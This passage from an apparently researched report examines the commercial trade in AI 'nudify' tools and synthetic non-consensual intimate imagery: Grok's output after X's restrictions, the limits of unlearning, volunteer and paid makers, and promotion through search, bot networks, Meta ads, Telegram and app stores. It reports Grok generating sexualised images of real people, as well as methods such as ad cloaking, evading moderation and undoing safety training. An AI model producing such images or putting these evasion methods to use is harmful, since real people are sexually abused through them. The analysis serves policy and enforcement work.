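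Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, found that Grok was still producing the pictures, although the institute thought it appeared to have stopped. They sampled public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March and examined 50,041 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as granted requests to sexualise a real person, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations. Leaving out 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture gives 2.94%. The cases occurred throughout the period and involved 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. This study is better evidence than the institute's on whether the ban worked, because it looked at what Grok produced, whereas the institute mainly counted requests.

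It is tempting to read the figures as a fall from 65% to 3%, but the two studies measured different things.

| | Period | Material | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Any sexualised picture, including swimwear | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Published in early January | Over 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
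| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | An explicit request to sexualise a real person, which Grok met | About 3% |

X's response shows that a company that controls a model's weights can limit abuse after release. Within about two weeks of the surge, X had made the feature much less useful for abuse for everyone who used it through the Grok account. Stability AI has never been able to do that with Stable Diffusion 1.x. But X acted only after a public outcry, when several governments were already investigating, and it left gaps it could have closed. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that sexualised deepfakes were still on the platform.

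Regulators also have a company to pursue in such a case, although pursuing it has been slow to produce results. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began a formal investigation of X on 12 January. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the investigation was still open on 14 October, had been narrowed to X's duties on illegal content, and had produced no finding. The European Commission has its own case. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats it as a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing rules.

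Grok's output is an uncertain guide to what closed models could do for the nudify trade. Fontana and colleagues explain that a person who wanted such a picture used to need a tool, a photograph, a private place to make the image and a separate channel to spread it. On X, one public reply was enough. Much of the volume probably came from that convenience and X's huge audience, and little from the quality of the model. There was also no competition between sellers. The episode shows that mass production of synthetic NCII doesn't require open weights, but it doesn't show that nearly 200 rival websites could get what they need from companies with closed models.

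The Grok surge does weaken the reasoning in the NTIA report. If a closed model can produce millions of sexualised images in nine days, open models no longer stand out for volume and speed, only for lasting availability. How much a closed model is used for such images depends on decisions its owner can reverse. In November 2025, weeks before the surge, Kamachee and colleagues measured how often Grok's video generator came up in sexual and ordinary Reddit forums. Its share of the sexual results was only 0.58 times its share of the ordinary ones, although xAI deliberately allowed sexual video. Within weeks, a new editing feature changed how Grok was used, and the restrictions then changed it again.

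### What commercial services run

If most nudify services already used closed models, open weights would matter much less to the trade than critics of open weights suppose. There is little direct evidence about which models these services use. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the NTIA report both describe nudify apps as built on open models, but neither presents a test of individual services.

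The 4chan study is little help here because it covers a non-commercial board and its attributions exclude partly redrawn photographs, the main product of most nudify services. *From Celebrities to Anyone* did find links there to Grok and Meta AI, and a few cases where people had bypassed the restrictions of general-purpose tools. Closed models therefore play some part in producing this material, at least on that board.

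The rest is inference from what would suit an operator. A service that sent thousands of undressing requests to a closed provider would risk losing its account without notice. It also could not install the sexual model variants and LoRAs that others have already made, and it would have to pay whatever the provider charged. An operator using open weights avoids all three problems. These are good reasons to expect most services to use open models, and I give them more weight than any existing count because they follow from how the business works.

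 Proof would have to come from a seized server, an operator's accounts or testimony in court.

### Safeguards applied before release

Kamachee and colleagues argue that steps developers take before publishing a model make misuse meaningfully harder, though they cannot prevent it. A developer can filter sexual images out of the training data or train a finished model to lose an ability, which is called unlearning. It can also offer the model as a hosted service first and fix any problems that appear there before releasing the weights.

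Few developers of open video models report taking any of these measures. Of the ten that Kamachee and colleagues examined, none mentioned unlearning or a staged release. Two said they had filtered sexual material from their training data. Alibaba said so in a single sentence about Wan, and CogVideoX's developers said so in an email that did not describe the procedure. The evidence from actual releases therefore comes mainly from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Wan, which support opposite conclusions.

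Laboratory results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. Cretu and others (2025), as cited by Kamachee and colleagues, found that a model trained on filtered data can always learn to make sexual images after enough further training. Carefully chosen prompts or a little further training can partly undo most unlearning methods. Some newer methods last longer. A model treated by Abdalla and others (2025) resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights, and could still learn from harmless pictures. That would stop a casual user, but perhaps not someone with time and a reason to continue.

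The main objection is that only one such person has to succeed. If restoring the ability costs a modifier $2,000 in labour and computing, and the resulting variant serves 10,000 customers, the safeguard has added 20 cents per customer. If every customer had to do the work separately, almost none would. The effect of safeguards added before release therefore depends on how easily people can share restored variants. Model-sharing sites can refuse such variants, but *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that 63% of the sexual variants that members of the 4chan board shared through one archive had disappeared from their original site at least once and were still available to download.

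Kamachee and colleagues reply that imperfect barriers still change what most people do. They draw a parallel with online piracy, citing a study which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. They add that many of the people who make synthetic NCII are teenagers with little skill. Both points are reasonable, but they support action against services and search listings better than they support filtering. Hiding a pirate site from search results makes it harder for customers to find, whereas filtering a base model hinders the people who modify it, not the teenager who uses a nudify website.

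Safeguards can still delay a good sexual variant of a model, lower its quality and force modifiers to repeat the work for each new base model. But they also hinder the production of sexual images of consenting adults, which requires nearly the same abilities as producing abusive images.

How much safeguards on new models can achieve depends on the best unprotected model already in circulation. For still images, that model's output is good enough to sell, and people were still using the Stable Diffusion family heavily in early 2026. Safeguards on new image models can limit further improvement but cannot remove what operators already have. Video quality is still improving quickly, so protecting the next generation of video models could make more difference, provided no developer releases a comparable model without protection.

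## Why people pay for what can be downloaded free

Stable Diffusion and Wan are free to download, and some people on 4chan make fake nudes for strangers without charging. Nudify services still find customers for much the same pictures. They sell the use of a computer that can run the model, the work of setting it up, a result within minutes and some apparent privacy. How much a buyer values this depends on the alternatives, which are learning to make the picture, asking a volunteer or commissioning somebody.

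### Running a model at home

A model runs at a reasonable speed only if its weights fit in a graphics card's memory. *From Celebrities to Anyone* lists the requirement as 8 GB for the image model SDXL and 24 GB for the video model Wan 2.1. Many gaming computers have a graphics card with 8 GB, but few home computers have one with 24 GB, and phones and ordinary office laptops have no separate graphics card. A person who owns only a phone therefore cannot practically run either model, and the owner of a typical gaming computer can make still images but will struggle with video.

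People can partly get around these limits by compressing a model to fit a smaller card, with some loss of quality, or by renting a card in a data centre. A guide shared by 4chan users explains how to cut the time needed to make a short Wan clip on consumer hardware from 50 minutes to 5. Even so, buying hardware makes little sense for an occasional user. The same study cites prices as low as $0.06 an image at nudify services, so a $600 graphics card would cost as much as 10,000 images. Someone who already owns a card for gaming pays only for electricity, though each image still takes time to make.

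Setup can take hours, which puts off customers, but some people enjoy it as part of the hobby. In *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, three of whom disclosed that they had made synthetic NCII. Eleven of the 28 had coding experience, and 16 had assembled their own combination of models, LoRAs and other software to make images. One described downloading perhaps 200 GB of files on a normal day. Several were drawn to the technical problem itself. Mink and colleagues recruited mainly from an active online community, so their sample is a poor guide to how many others would enjoy the work.

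People who can make their own images may still use a service. One of the three interviewees who had made synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) trained models on images of real people and also used nudify apps. Another interviewee, who had built a tool for making sexual images from text, received more requests for an undressing feature than for any other, and refused to add it. Nudify services supply that feature, and some also offer customer support and other standard parts of an online business, according to an article published by USENIX, a computing association.

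Privacy is a weaker reason to pay than customers may think. A service keeps the request off forums and hides the customer from classmates and colleagues, but its operator receives the photograph and often a login and a payment as well. The customer is also exposed to anyone who later obtains the operator's records. Running a model at home avoids this exposure, and one of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed called privacy the "number one concern" for many friends who did so.

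### Asking a volunteer

People without the hardware or patience to run a model themselves can ask on a forum. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 posts from one general-interest 4chan board and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, all made between 9 June and 21 November 2025. The 4chan posts came from a running discussion of synthetic NCII, which members restarted whenever it reached the site's length limit. The researchers labelled 400 of these posts by hand, using categories such as requesting, sharing and teaching, and then used software to label the rest. They worked only from text and did not view any images.

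The study found 26,523 requests on 4chan. It counted a request as filled if somebody replied with media or with a resource such as a LoRA, and only 983 (3.7%) were filled. Of the 17,702 requests for a picture, 62 (0.4%) were filled.

The 0.4% figure is probably too low. About 42% of all posts in the discussion carried an image or video, and 7,365 of the picture requests drew at least one reply or reaction. If those responses had contained pictures even a tenth as often as posts in general, about 300 requests would have counted as filled. Medeiros and colleagues acknowledge that their software tended to miss labels it should have applied, so it may have overlooked filled requests. The count would also have missed any picture that a maker posted without linking it to the request.

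Requests were answered much more often on the board that *From Celebrities to Anyone* examined, where 3,814 of the 16,876 requests identified over 41 days in early 2026, or 22.6%, received a response. The study found 61 active providers, which it defined as named users who had each posted at least five items. Together they posted 4,981 items of synthetic NCII, about a fifth of the total, and the busiest posted 780. They also started the five threads that received the most requests. There may be more such prolific makers, because 91% of the board's posts were anonymous and a prolific anonymous maker looks the same as many occasional ones.

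Part of the gap between 0.4% and 22.6% arises because the studies covered different kinds of boards. Medeiros and colleagues studied a group that mainly showed off its work and traded tools, while the later study covered a board for adult requests. The two studies may include some of the same people, because the group moved to the request board on 21 November 2025. Medeiros and colleagues stopped collecting posts that day because of the move.

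The papers also measured responses differently. *It Takes a Forum* counted only direct replies. *From Celebrities to Anyone* used face recognition to look for the requested person anywhere in the same thread, or searched for the name if the request had no photograph. The paper says it probably missed some responses because faces were unclear. It could also have counted an unrelated picture of a popular celebrity as a response. Neither percentage is precise, but on both boards most people who asked for a free picture apparently did not get one.

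### Who the requests are about

Of the items on the request board, 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities (60.3% of videos and 53.5% of images). *From Celebrities to Anyone* contrasts this with 4.7% in earlier studies and describes a shift from public figures to people in users' own social circles. Some of the difference must come from the choice of venue, because MrDeepFakes, which supplied much of the earlier evidence, officially allowed only celebrities, and the request board has no such rule. The true share could also be several points higher or lower, because an AI system classified who was a celebrity and was right for 88 of 100 test images.

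The requests target private individuals more often, in 12,615 of 16,876 cases, or about three-quarters. Volunteers filled 21.7% of these and 25.2% of requests for celebrities. Nearly 10,000 requests for pictures of private people, made in under six weeks, went unanswered, although some people may have asked more than once.

Volunteers also choose whom they will help. Six of the ten most active makers started threads with their own rules. One accepted only Asian targets and no celebrities. Another asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, and promised people who revealed more a better chance of getting a picture. Requesters can therefore give up some privacy to get a free picture, and attaching a name to the image exposes the target to further harm. Some makers work unpaid for recognition, and some use the free pictures as a portfolio, adding contact details for private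 commissions, which are typically paid.

### Learning from other users

People who fail to get a picture can learn to make one, and members of the 4chan discussion offered plenty of help. About 75% of requests for resources were for tools for working independently, such as models, LoRAs and prompts. Members posted the same guides each time the discussion restarted, and these led to 156 LoRAs depicting 141 female celebrities. When one user asked how to make pictures of people he knew, another, who said he had made a LoRA of every girl he knew, told him to follow the guide with his own photographs.

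Medeiros and colleagues tried to trace whether such help leads onlookers to start making images. They could follow only the 391 people who posted under a name, of whom 172 shared synthetic NCII. During the study, 71 of those 172 switched to making images from another role, usually general conversation. Of those 71, 40 (56.3%) had earlier interacted with people who teach.

The figures do not show whether teaching led these makers to start. Someone who has already decided to make images has good reason to seek out a teacher. Frequent posters are also more likely both to meet a teacher and to post a picture eventually, even if neither leads to the other. The study does not report how many equally active users dealt with teachers and never made anything, which one would at least need to know to separate these explanations. Named users, who wrote under 5% of the posts, may also differ from everyone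 else, and some may have made images anonymously before they appeared to start. Teaching may well help people who already want to learn do so faster, but the size of its effect is unknown.

Participants in the discussion were much less friendly to paid services than to shared LoRAs. About 90% of reactions to a shared LoRA were positive, while 30% of reactions to links to commercial nudify products were negative. On Reddit, by contrast, 3,683 of the posts and comments mentioned a commercial nudify app, often with a referral link. Some customers there complained that an app had disappeared or removed their credits, which is a risk of paying in advance for something illicit.

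### Commissioning a maker

Before cheap services spread, a buyer who wanted a particular picture usually needed a skilled person to make it. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the best record of that trade. It uses the site's public posts, collected in October and November 2023, about 18 months before the site closed. The posts included 830 requests that offered payment and 411 that did not. Of the paid requests, 94.7% received a reply, with a median wait of 16 hours, compared with 72.9% and five days for unpaid requests.

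One seller responded to 531 requests, and the busiest sellers often sent stock messages inviting the buyer to talk privately, so a reply was only the start of a deal. Even so, the gap in waiting times is good evidence that money attracted sellers' attention.

Most negotiations took place in private, so Han and colleagues found prices in only 58 posts. The average was $87.50 for a video, and prices ranged from $1 to $1,500. The highest was a moderator's estimate for a scene so difficult that a special-effects professional would have to make it by hand. Another moderator, who also sold videos and stood to gain from the advice, warned buyers that anything priced between $10 and $50 was poor work.

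These prices partly reflected the labour involved. Experienced members recommended collecting 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the target's face, and half the threads in the forum's sections on sexual deepfake videos were about solving technical problems. Newer tools that needed only one picture were already taking over simple jobs. Han and colleagues describe a market that had split into quick, cheap fakes from apps and expensive custom videos that buyers and makers described as art.

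Some buyers evaded the site's celebrity rule. One asked for a video of someone he described as his partner, supplied a few photographs and said he received the video within a week. A moderator warned another customer, who wanted a video of himself, that nothing would stop the maker from putting it online, which is a risk with any commission.

Commissions continued after the site closed. Mink and colleagues spoke to two makers who had turned down paid requests for synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery, including one for pictures of the customer's mother or sister. A third had accepted money to train a LoRA of a stranger and never asked what the client did with it. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reports more than 1,700 paid deepfake creation services, compared with just over 200 nudify tools.

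Civitai's bounties were a more organised kind of commission. Ghosh and colleagues describe them as serving users who lack the time or expertise to make things themselves. 84% of the bounties ended in an award, while fewer than a quarter of the free requests on 4chan received a response. This again suggests that payment improves the odds, though the comparison is loose because most bounties did not involve real people.

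### Cost, delay, skill and legal risk

The legal risk depends on both the country and the method. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) explains that the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made publishing such images a federal crime in the United States, punishable by up to two years in prison. Medeiros and colleagues point out that the Act covers people who share the images and platforms that host them, but not people who request them or teach others. An American who makes a picture and keeps it private may therefore break no federal law, although some states go further. In Britain, a customer takes a legal risk with every method.

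| | Cost to the buyer | Delay | Skill | Exposure to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to make it | A graphics card with about 8 GB of memory for images or 24 GB for video, or rented computing | Setup time that no study has measured, then minutes for each item | Enough to install and adjust the software | Britain: an offence to create it. US federal law: an offence to publish it |
| Ask a volunteer | Nothing, though some makers want personal details | Often no response; on MrDeepFakes, a median of five days to a first reply | None | Britain: an offence to request it. US federal law: falls on the volunteer who posts it |
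| Commission a maker | $87.50 on average for a video in 2023 | A median of 16 hours to a first reply, then up to a week in one reported case | None | Britain: an offence to request it. US federal law: unclear for private delivery |
| Use a nudify service | From $0.06 an image | Minutes | None | Britain: an offence for the customer, and now for the provider. US federal law: falls on a customer who publishes the result |

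American federal law therefore bears most heavily on the volunteers who post in public and keep the free supply going. Some members of the 4chan discussion had noticed this and moved their more extreme images to private groups on an encrypted messaging app, believing that the Act did not apply there. If more volunteers do the same, newcomers will find free pictures harder to get, and a service that advertises openly will look like the easier option.

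### Which buyers pay

No study has asked a representative group of nudify customers why they pay, so their reasons have to be inferred by comparing their options. Paid services probably lose most people who want pictures of celebrities, because those people can use the free likeness models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. They also lose hobbyists who own a suitable graphics card and enjoy the work. Buyers who want a long or complicated video may still prefer a skilled maker, although better video models are likely to reduce that trade.

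The customers who remain want a picture of somebody they know. Free libraries are little use to them because nobody has made a LoRA of their classmate or colleague, and a volunteer will probably ignore the request. They may own only a phone and want only a few pictures, so learning to make them isn't worthwhile, and many would rather not describe the target to strangers. A service solves these problems for a few cents or dollars. Mink and colleagues expect that removing nudify tools would do little to stop skilled makers. Removal would affect these customers much more, because they have no equally easy way to get the same picture.

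## How services find customers

The most likely customers want a picture with little effort, so a nudify service has to reach them and win them over quickly. Marketers call the path from hearing about a product to paying for it a funnel, because people drop out at every step. For nudify services, the steps are discovering a service, visiting it, trying it for free, paying, coming back and sometimes recruiting others. Researchers can observe much of the discovery and recruitment, but only the operators know how many visitors try the tool and how many of those pay.

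### Where visits come from

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, again using Similarweb's estimates, traced the sources of the ten largest sites' 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026. The table's first three columns are the institute's figures, and the last is an inference from who controls each route.

| How visitors arrived | Visits | Share | Who could interrupt the route |
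|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5% | Domain registrars, hosting companies, internet providers |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25% | Search engines |
| Links on other websites (referrals) | 26 million | 16.1% | Adult sites, publishers of list articles, affiliate-software firms |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% | Social media companies |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% | Advertising networks |

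Analytics firms generally count a visit as direct when they cannot identify a page that led to it. The visitor may have typed the address, used a bookmark, or opened a link in a messaging app or a document. If someone clicks on a Facebook advertisement, bookmarks the site and returns four times, the statistics will show one visit from social media and four direct visits, although the advertisement led to all five. Search figures also don't show how visitors first learned of a service, since anyone who searches for it by name must have heard of it somewhere else.

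The shares for social media and advertising are therefore best read as minimums. Removing an advertisement can prevent a first visit and any that would have followed, but it doesn't stop people who already know the address. Blocking the address affects them too, at least until they learn the new one.

The ten largest sites may also find customers differently from the rest. According to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, the most popular services often rely on adult websites and content creators to send them customers. Social media advertisements typically promote smaller sites and apps, with tens of thousands of visits or downloads. A crackdown on those advertisements would probably hurt new services more than established ones.

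### Search results and list articles

Finding a nudify service takes no special knowledge. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue entered simple terms into Google, Bing and Yahoo, all three returned links to such tools on the first page. Many of the top results were articles listing the best apps or Telegram bots. Some were published by small outlets covering technology or pornography, and others by unrelated websites, including one about crochet. A few articles recommended tools for undressing women but also said that ethical use requires the subject's permission.

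Some promoters manipulate search rankings. Between August and October 2025, Patane found Google results that led to promotional PDFs on dozens of university and government websites, including Harvard Business School's. Search engines tend to treat such websites as trustworthy, so a planted document can rank higher there than on an unknown site. The PDFs repeated common search terms and contained "try" buttons that sent readers to a service.

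Patane also found 54 public conversations on Blackbox.ai, an AI platform, in which someone had asked for promotional articles that were "ready to rank on Google". Google then listed some of the conversations in its results. Twenty-two of the 54 promoted the same nudify service, and others promoted AI companions or adult entertainment. The same profile page appeared in 44 of the conversations, so one person or group probably produced most of them. Patane thinks the people who use these methods are probably affiliates, who earn a commission on the customers they refer.

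Search is the largest route that a few companies control. The total of 40 million visits combines searches for "undress" with searches for a particular service's name, so not all of the visits represent people discovering a service. Demoting list articles would mainly affect people who search for "undress".

Chatbots are a less reliable source of recommendations. The institute asked six of them, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, for a list of nudify apps, and all six refused. But Patane saw Grok name services and link to them in public replies on X when users asked which app had produced an altered picture. Under a British government post about banning nudify services, one user asked Grok to list the websites that the ban might affect.

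### YouTube and X

YouTube sent the ten largest sites 1.82 million visits in the three months, almost a third of their social media traffic. X sent 1.3 million, Reddit 691,000, Facebook 464,000 and Instagram 391,000. TikTok sent fewer than 4,000, although the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found many videos there promoting nudify tools.

Many of the YouTube videos offer a discount. In February and March 2026, Patane identified 25 channels with videos about discount codes for "Undress AI" or about installing modified versions of apps. The discount videos sent viewers to ordinary coupon websites, where clicking an offer often opened the service. It is unclear whether the channels' owners worked for the services, earned commissions or only wanted viewers. YouTube's rules prohibit content that directs people to sexually explicit sites, and the institute argues that this ban should logically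 cover nudify services.

Promotion on X relies much more on volume. Patane describes a network of about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated or fake, that has advertised one service since April 2025. By the end of February 2026, the accounts had posted more than 74,000 times, an average of fewer than two posts each. Every post followed one of 16 templates, which typically called the tool "insane" and ended with three hashtags about undressing.

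Patane examined the network's ten busiest accounts over one week and found that hardly anyone had reacted to their posts. The operators may not need reactions, since hashtags can put the posts in front of people who search X for such a tool. Because the posts are spread over thousands of accounts, suspending any one account achieves little. In the institute's sample, though, promotional posts with a video drew 891 engagements on average, compared with 21 for text alone, and the most successful drew more than 33,500.

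X's policies prohibit links to harmful external sites, but the institute could still reach all ten of the largest services from X. Indicator also found that one popular service was paying X for an account with a blue badge.

### Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, prohibits advertisements for nudify services and announced on 11 June 2025 that it had developed technology to detect them. Indicator still counted at least 9,156 that ran from 10 September onwards, bringing its 2025 total to more than 25,000. Indicator's *Explicit ads for nudifiers and AI girlfriend apps continue to plague Meta* identified over 1,000 advertisements for nudify services and more than 2,000 for AI-girlfriend apps and sites, most of them placed after the June announcement. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company had removed them and disabled the accounts responsible,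 and that it was still investing in detection.

The advertisements continued in 2026. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, counted 11,336 between February and the start of September. These advertisements reached millions of people. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but that figure overstates how well users were protected, because an advertisement can attract customers before Meta takes it down.

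Meta told Mantzarlis that criminals were adapting their tactics to get round moderation, and there is good evidence of this. Patane found four networks of Facebook pages whose advertisements avoided words such as "undress" and promised "spicy" or "naughty" videos, beside pictures partly hidden by emojis or black boxes. The advertisements linked to harmless-looking addresses that redirected visitors. Some of the sites also used cloaking, which shows an innocent page to automated checkers and the real one to people.

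Of the 11,336 advertisements, 5,909 promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Checking new advertisements against those reports should have caught many of these, whatever their wording, so adaptation alone doesn't explain how the advertisements got through.

Some of the advertisements come through Meta's own business partners. China blocks Facebook, so Chinese companies generally advertise on it through one of eleven authorised agencies. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, examined one of these agencies, GatherOne, in *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* (July 2026). The group found 210 Facebook pages that named GatherOne as advertiser and payer and had run 30,800 advertisements for face-swap and other AI apps. More than 7,600 of these advertisements promoted apps that the group had confirmed could undress women or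 put them into pornographic scenes. It could not test some of the other apps because they had left the app stores or kept features behind a paywall. These numbers cover only the European Union, where the law requires Meta to disclose who paid for advertisements.

At least two dozen of the pages kept advertising after Meta had removed some of their earlier ads. The Tech Transparency Project suggests that Meta tolerates this because Chinese advertisers brought it $18.35 billion in 2024. The money is a plausible motive, but the evidence of weak enforcement is clearer than the evidence of intent. Meta told Bloomberg that it takes "aggressive steps" against nudify apps and that advertisers who break its rules risk fines and closed accounts. GatherOne said it had stopped accepting new advertising accounts for nudify, face-swap and AI-girlfriend services.

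Indicator found that some of these advertisements led to services that failed to deliver the promised nudes, and concluded that scammers had entered the business. One website imitated the branding of a large, established service.

### Telegram as shop and signpost

The messaging app Telegram lets developers run bots, which are automated accounts that people can message. A customer sends a photograph to a nudify bot, receives the altered picture in the same conversation, and can usually pay there too, with Telegram's own currency. Customers can therefore find, try and pay for a service within one app.

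The Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected links to 901 Telegram accounts, channels and groups from social media posts and judged 148 of them relevant with medium or high confidence. These included at least 36 nudify bots and two channels, each with around 74,000 members, for sharing the resulting pictures. Some other channels only published lists of websites and bots. The survey could not cover private groups, so the true numbers are almost certainly higher.

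Website statistics miss most activity on Telegram because customers who use a bot there don't need to visit a website. Telegram sent only about 248,000 visits to the ten largest sites, or 0.15% of the total, though some visits that began on Telegram may have been counted as direct.

Telegram's terms prohibit illegal pornography and the encouragement of illegal acts in public channels and bots. A 2024 *Wired* investigation cited by the institute found that the company seemed to remove nudify bots only when journalists alerted it, and that new ones soon replaced them. Operators list a backup bot or website in a bot's description so that existing customers can still find the service if the bot is removed.

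### App stores

A service listed in Apple's or Google's app store appears to have passed a check, an impression that a website cannot easily give. Google prohibits apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank, and Apple prohibits "overtly sexual or pornographic material".

The best-known figures on how these services reach customers through app stores come from the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published in January 2026. The group searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", added apps from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC, and tested them on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. It identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, including 38 that were in both, for a total of 64 different apps. AppMagic, an analytics firm, estimated that people had downloaded the apps 705 million times and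 that the apps had earned $117 million.

Both totals cover each app's whole lifetime and every use, so neither measures the nudify trade alone. Many of the apps were general video generators or face-swap tools, and one let users try on outfits. Its Polish developer told the group that the app was not meant to undress anyone and released an update to block such pictures. The group also counted apps that could only put a woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing, and some it could not test but which displayed suitable templates. The report gives individual download figures for seven apps. These add up to about 34 million, less than 5% of the 705 million, so readers cannot tell which apps account for most of the total.

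The revenue works out at about 17 cents per download. Most people who installed one of these apps presumably paid nothing.

A second investigation, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published in April, examined whether the stores themselves lead people to such apps. Researchers entered seven search terms in each store and tested the first ten results for each term. Of the distinct apps they found, 18 of 46 in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could show a woman nude or scantily dressed. Both stores also displayed ads for such apps in some results. Apple's autocomplete suggestions led to nine nudify apps and Google's to two. AppMagic's totals for the apps in this investigation were 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue. Some of these apps were also in January's investigation, so adding the two sets of totals would count them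 twice.

Apple declined to comment on the April findings. Google said that it investigates reported violations and had suspended many of the apps. At least one app that surfaced this way used a closed model, Grok, to generate its images. Its developer, a small operator in Tokyo, said he'd had "no idea" that Grok could produce such extreme content.

App stores have difficulty detecting general-purpose apps that can be used to make fake nudes. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps by hand and found that 109 could produce them, as Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reported in June 2026. Another 16 refused only some attempts. These apps never have to mention undressing, so a store that screens names and descriptions will miss them. To catch them, the store would have to test what they do.

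Testing an app can fail to reveal what it offers if the app behaves differently for the tester. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026) summarises a *Wired* investigation into connected apps that presented themselves as everyday tools, such as a maker of pet portraits. After installation, the app sent a server information about where the user had come from, which determined the version shown. Users who had clicked on one of the network's Facebook or Instagram advertisements could see templates for pornographic deepfakes, while those who found the same app by browsing the store saw pet portraits.

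*日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) reports that AI Forensics, whose researcher uncovered the network, linked 444 app records to it and found more than 84,000 Meta advertisements since January 2026 that fitted its pattern. On 11 September, only 27 of the apps were still in Google's store and 21 in Apple's. The advertisement count is more than seven times Mantzarlis's for a similar period. AI Forensics searched for the wording and other features of one network's advertisements, while Mantzarlis counted advertisements for websites that promised to undress people. Either Indicator's counts are far too low or the pattern also matched many harmless advertisements.

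Apple said the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them and the developers changed the content afterwards. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts connected to the network's websites. Apple could see only the harmless app and Meta only the advertisement, but a reviewer needed both to reach the hidden version.

### Free trials and repeat visits

Most services offer new visitors a free trial, which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found was usually one to five images. The trial reassures customers who couldn't get their money back from a dishonest seller. It also lets visitors abuse someone's photograph without paying, so the number of paying customers understates how many people make these images.

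Some apps request payment when the result appears. In one of the Tech Transparency Project's tests, an app blurred the finished picture and required a subscription to reveal it, though a thumbnail showed the nude woman clearly. Another app gave users up to four free videos a day if they watched advertisements, which lets the developer earn money from people who never subscribe.

Indicator reports that the largest services appear to have a reliable stream of repeat customers, and the traffic estimates support this. The ten largest sites received about 54 million visits a month, while all the sites with traffic data had a combined total of about 40 million unique visitors a month. Even if all of those visitors had gone to the ten largest sites, they would have averaged 1.3 visits each a month. The real average must be higher, because many people went only to the smaller sites. A repeat visit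 is not necessarily a repeat purchase, but it gives the service another chance to sell.

### Commissions and credits

Some services pay other people to find customers. In an affiliate programme, the service gives each promoter a personal link and pays a share of what people spend after following it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found dedicated affiliate or referral pages on at least 12 of the 181 sites it studied, and mentions of such programmes on several more. One service offered up to 40% of revenue, with weekly payouts. Another managed its programme with software sold to legitimate online shops.

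The service offering 40% claims to have paid affiliates more than $2.6 million. Patane could not verify a claim of the same amount by a prominent service, and there is reason to doubt the figure because it appears in material meant to attract new affiliates. If it were true and every affiliate had earned the full 40%, the customers they referred would have spent more than $6.5 million. Lower commission rates would imply higher sales.

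Affiliate programmes reduce an operator's risk as well as its workload. The operator pays affiliates only when a customer pays, and the affiliates post the spam or plant the PDFs. When a platform bans an affiliate, the service loses one promoter and can carry on with the others.

Ordinary customers receive smaller rewards, usually credits to make more images. Some TikTok users said they got free credits for each promotional video they posted. One Reddit user advertised an offer of two credits for each purchase a friend made.

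Medeiros and colleagues measured how often users in six Reddit communities promoted commercial nudify apps with referral links. Of 17,386 users, 1,543 mentioned such an app, and 1,021 of those (66%) also posted a referral link. The percentage covers only people who discuss these apps in public, and they may be a small and unusual group of customers. It may also be somewhat high, because the researchers built their list of 54 apps from posts that contained links and so could have missed apps that people discussed without links.

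Most promoters were active only briefly. They posted referral links 2.4 times on average, and even the ten busiest did so on fewer than 15 of the 165 days. Posting more often didn't help much, since the ten most prolific promoters received an average of 0.06 replies per post. Adding a link beneath an already popular post worked better, and one post about a Telegram bot collected more than 380 replies containing referral links. Some of these repliers were probably automated. Others offered to trade clicks with strangers, which earned credits for both without bringing in anyone new.

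In the posts that Medeiros and colleagues quote, services reward customers only for bringing in new customers directly. The paper compares this to multi-level marketing, but it is closer to a refer-a-friend scheme, because in multi-level marketing sellers also earn money from the sales of people they recruit. Either arrangement gives customers a reason to advertise the service in public, even if they only want free images for themselves.

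The rewards appear to drive the posting. In October 2025, the app with the most Reddit mentions changed its terms so it could end its reward schemes and remove credits from accounts. Mentions then fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. This is a single case, and some users moved to other apps. Reddit could also act against such promotion, since software can recognise the codes in referral links, but none of the ten busiest promoters had been banned from the communities where they posted.

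## Prices, payments and revenue

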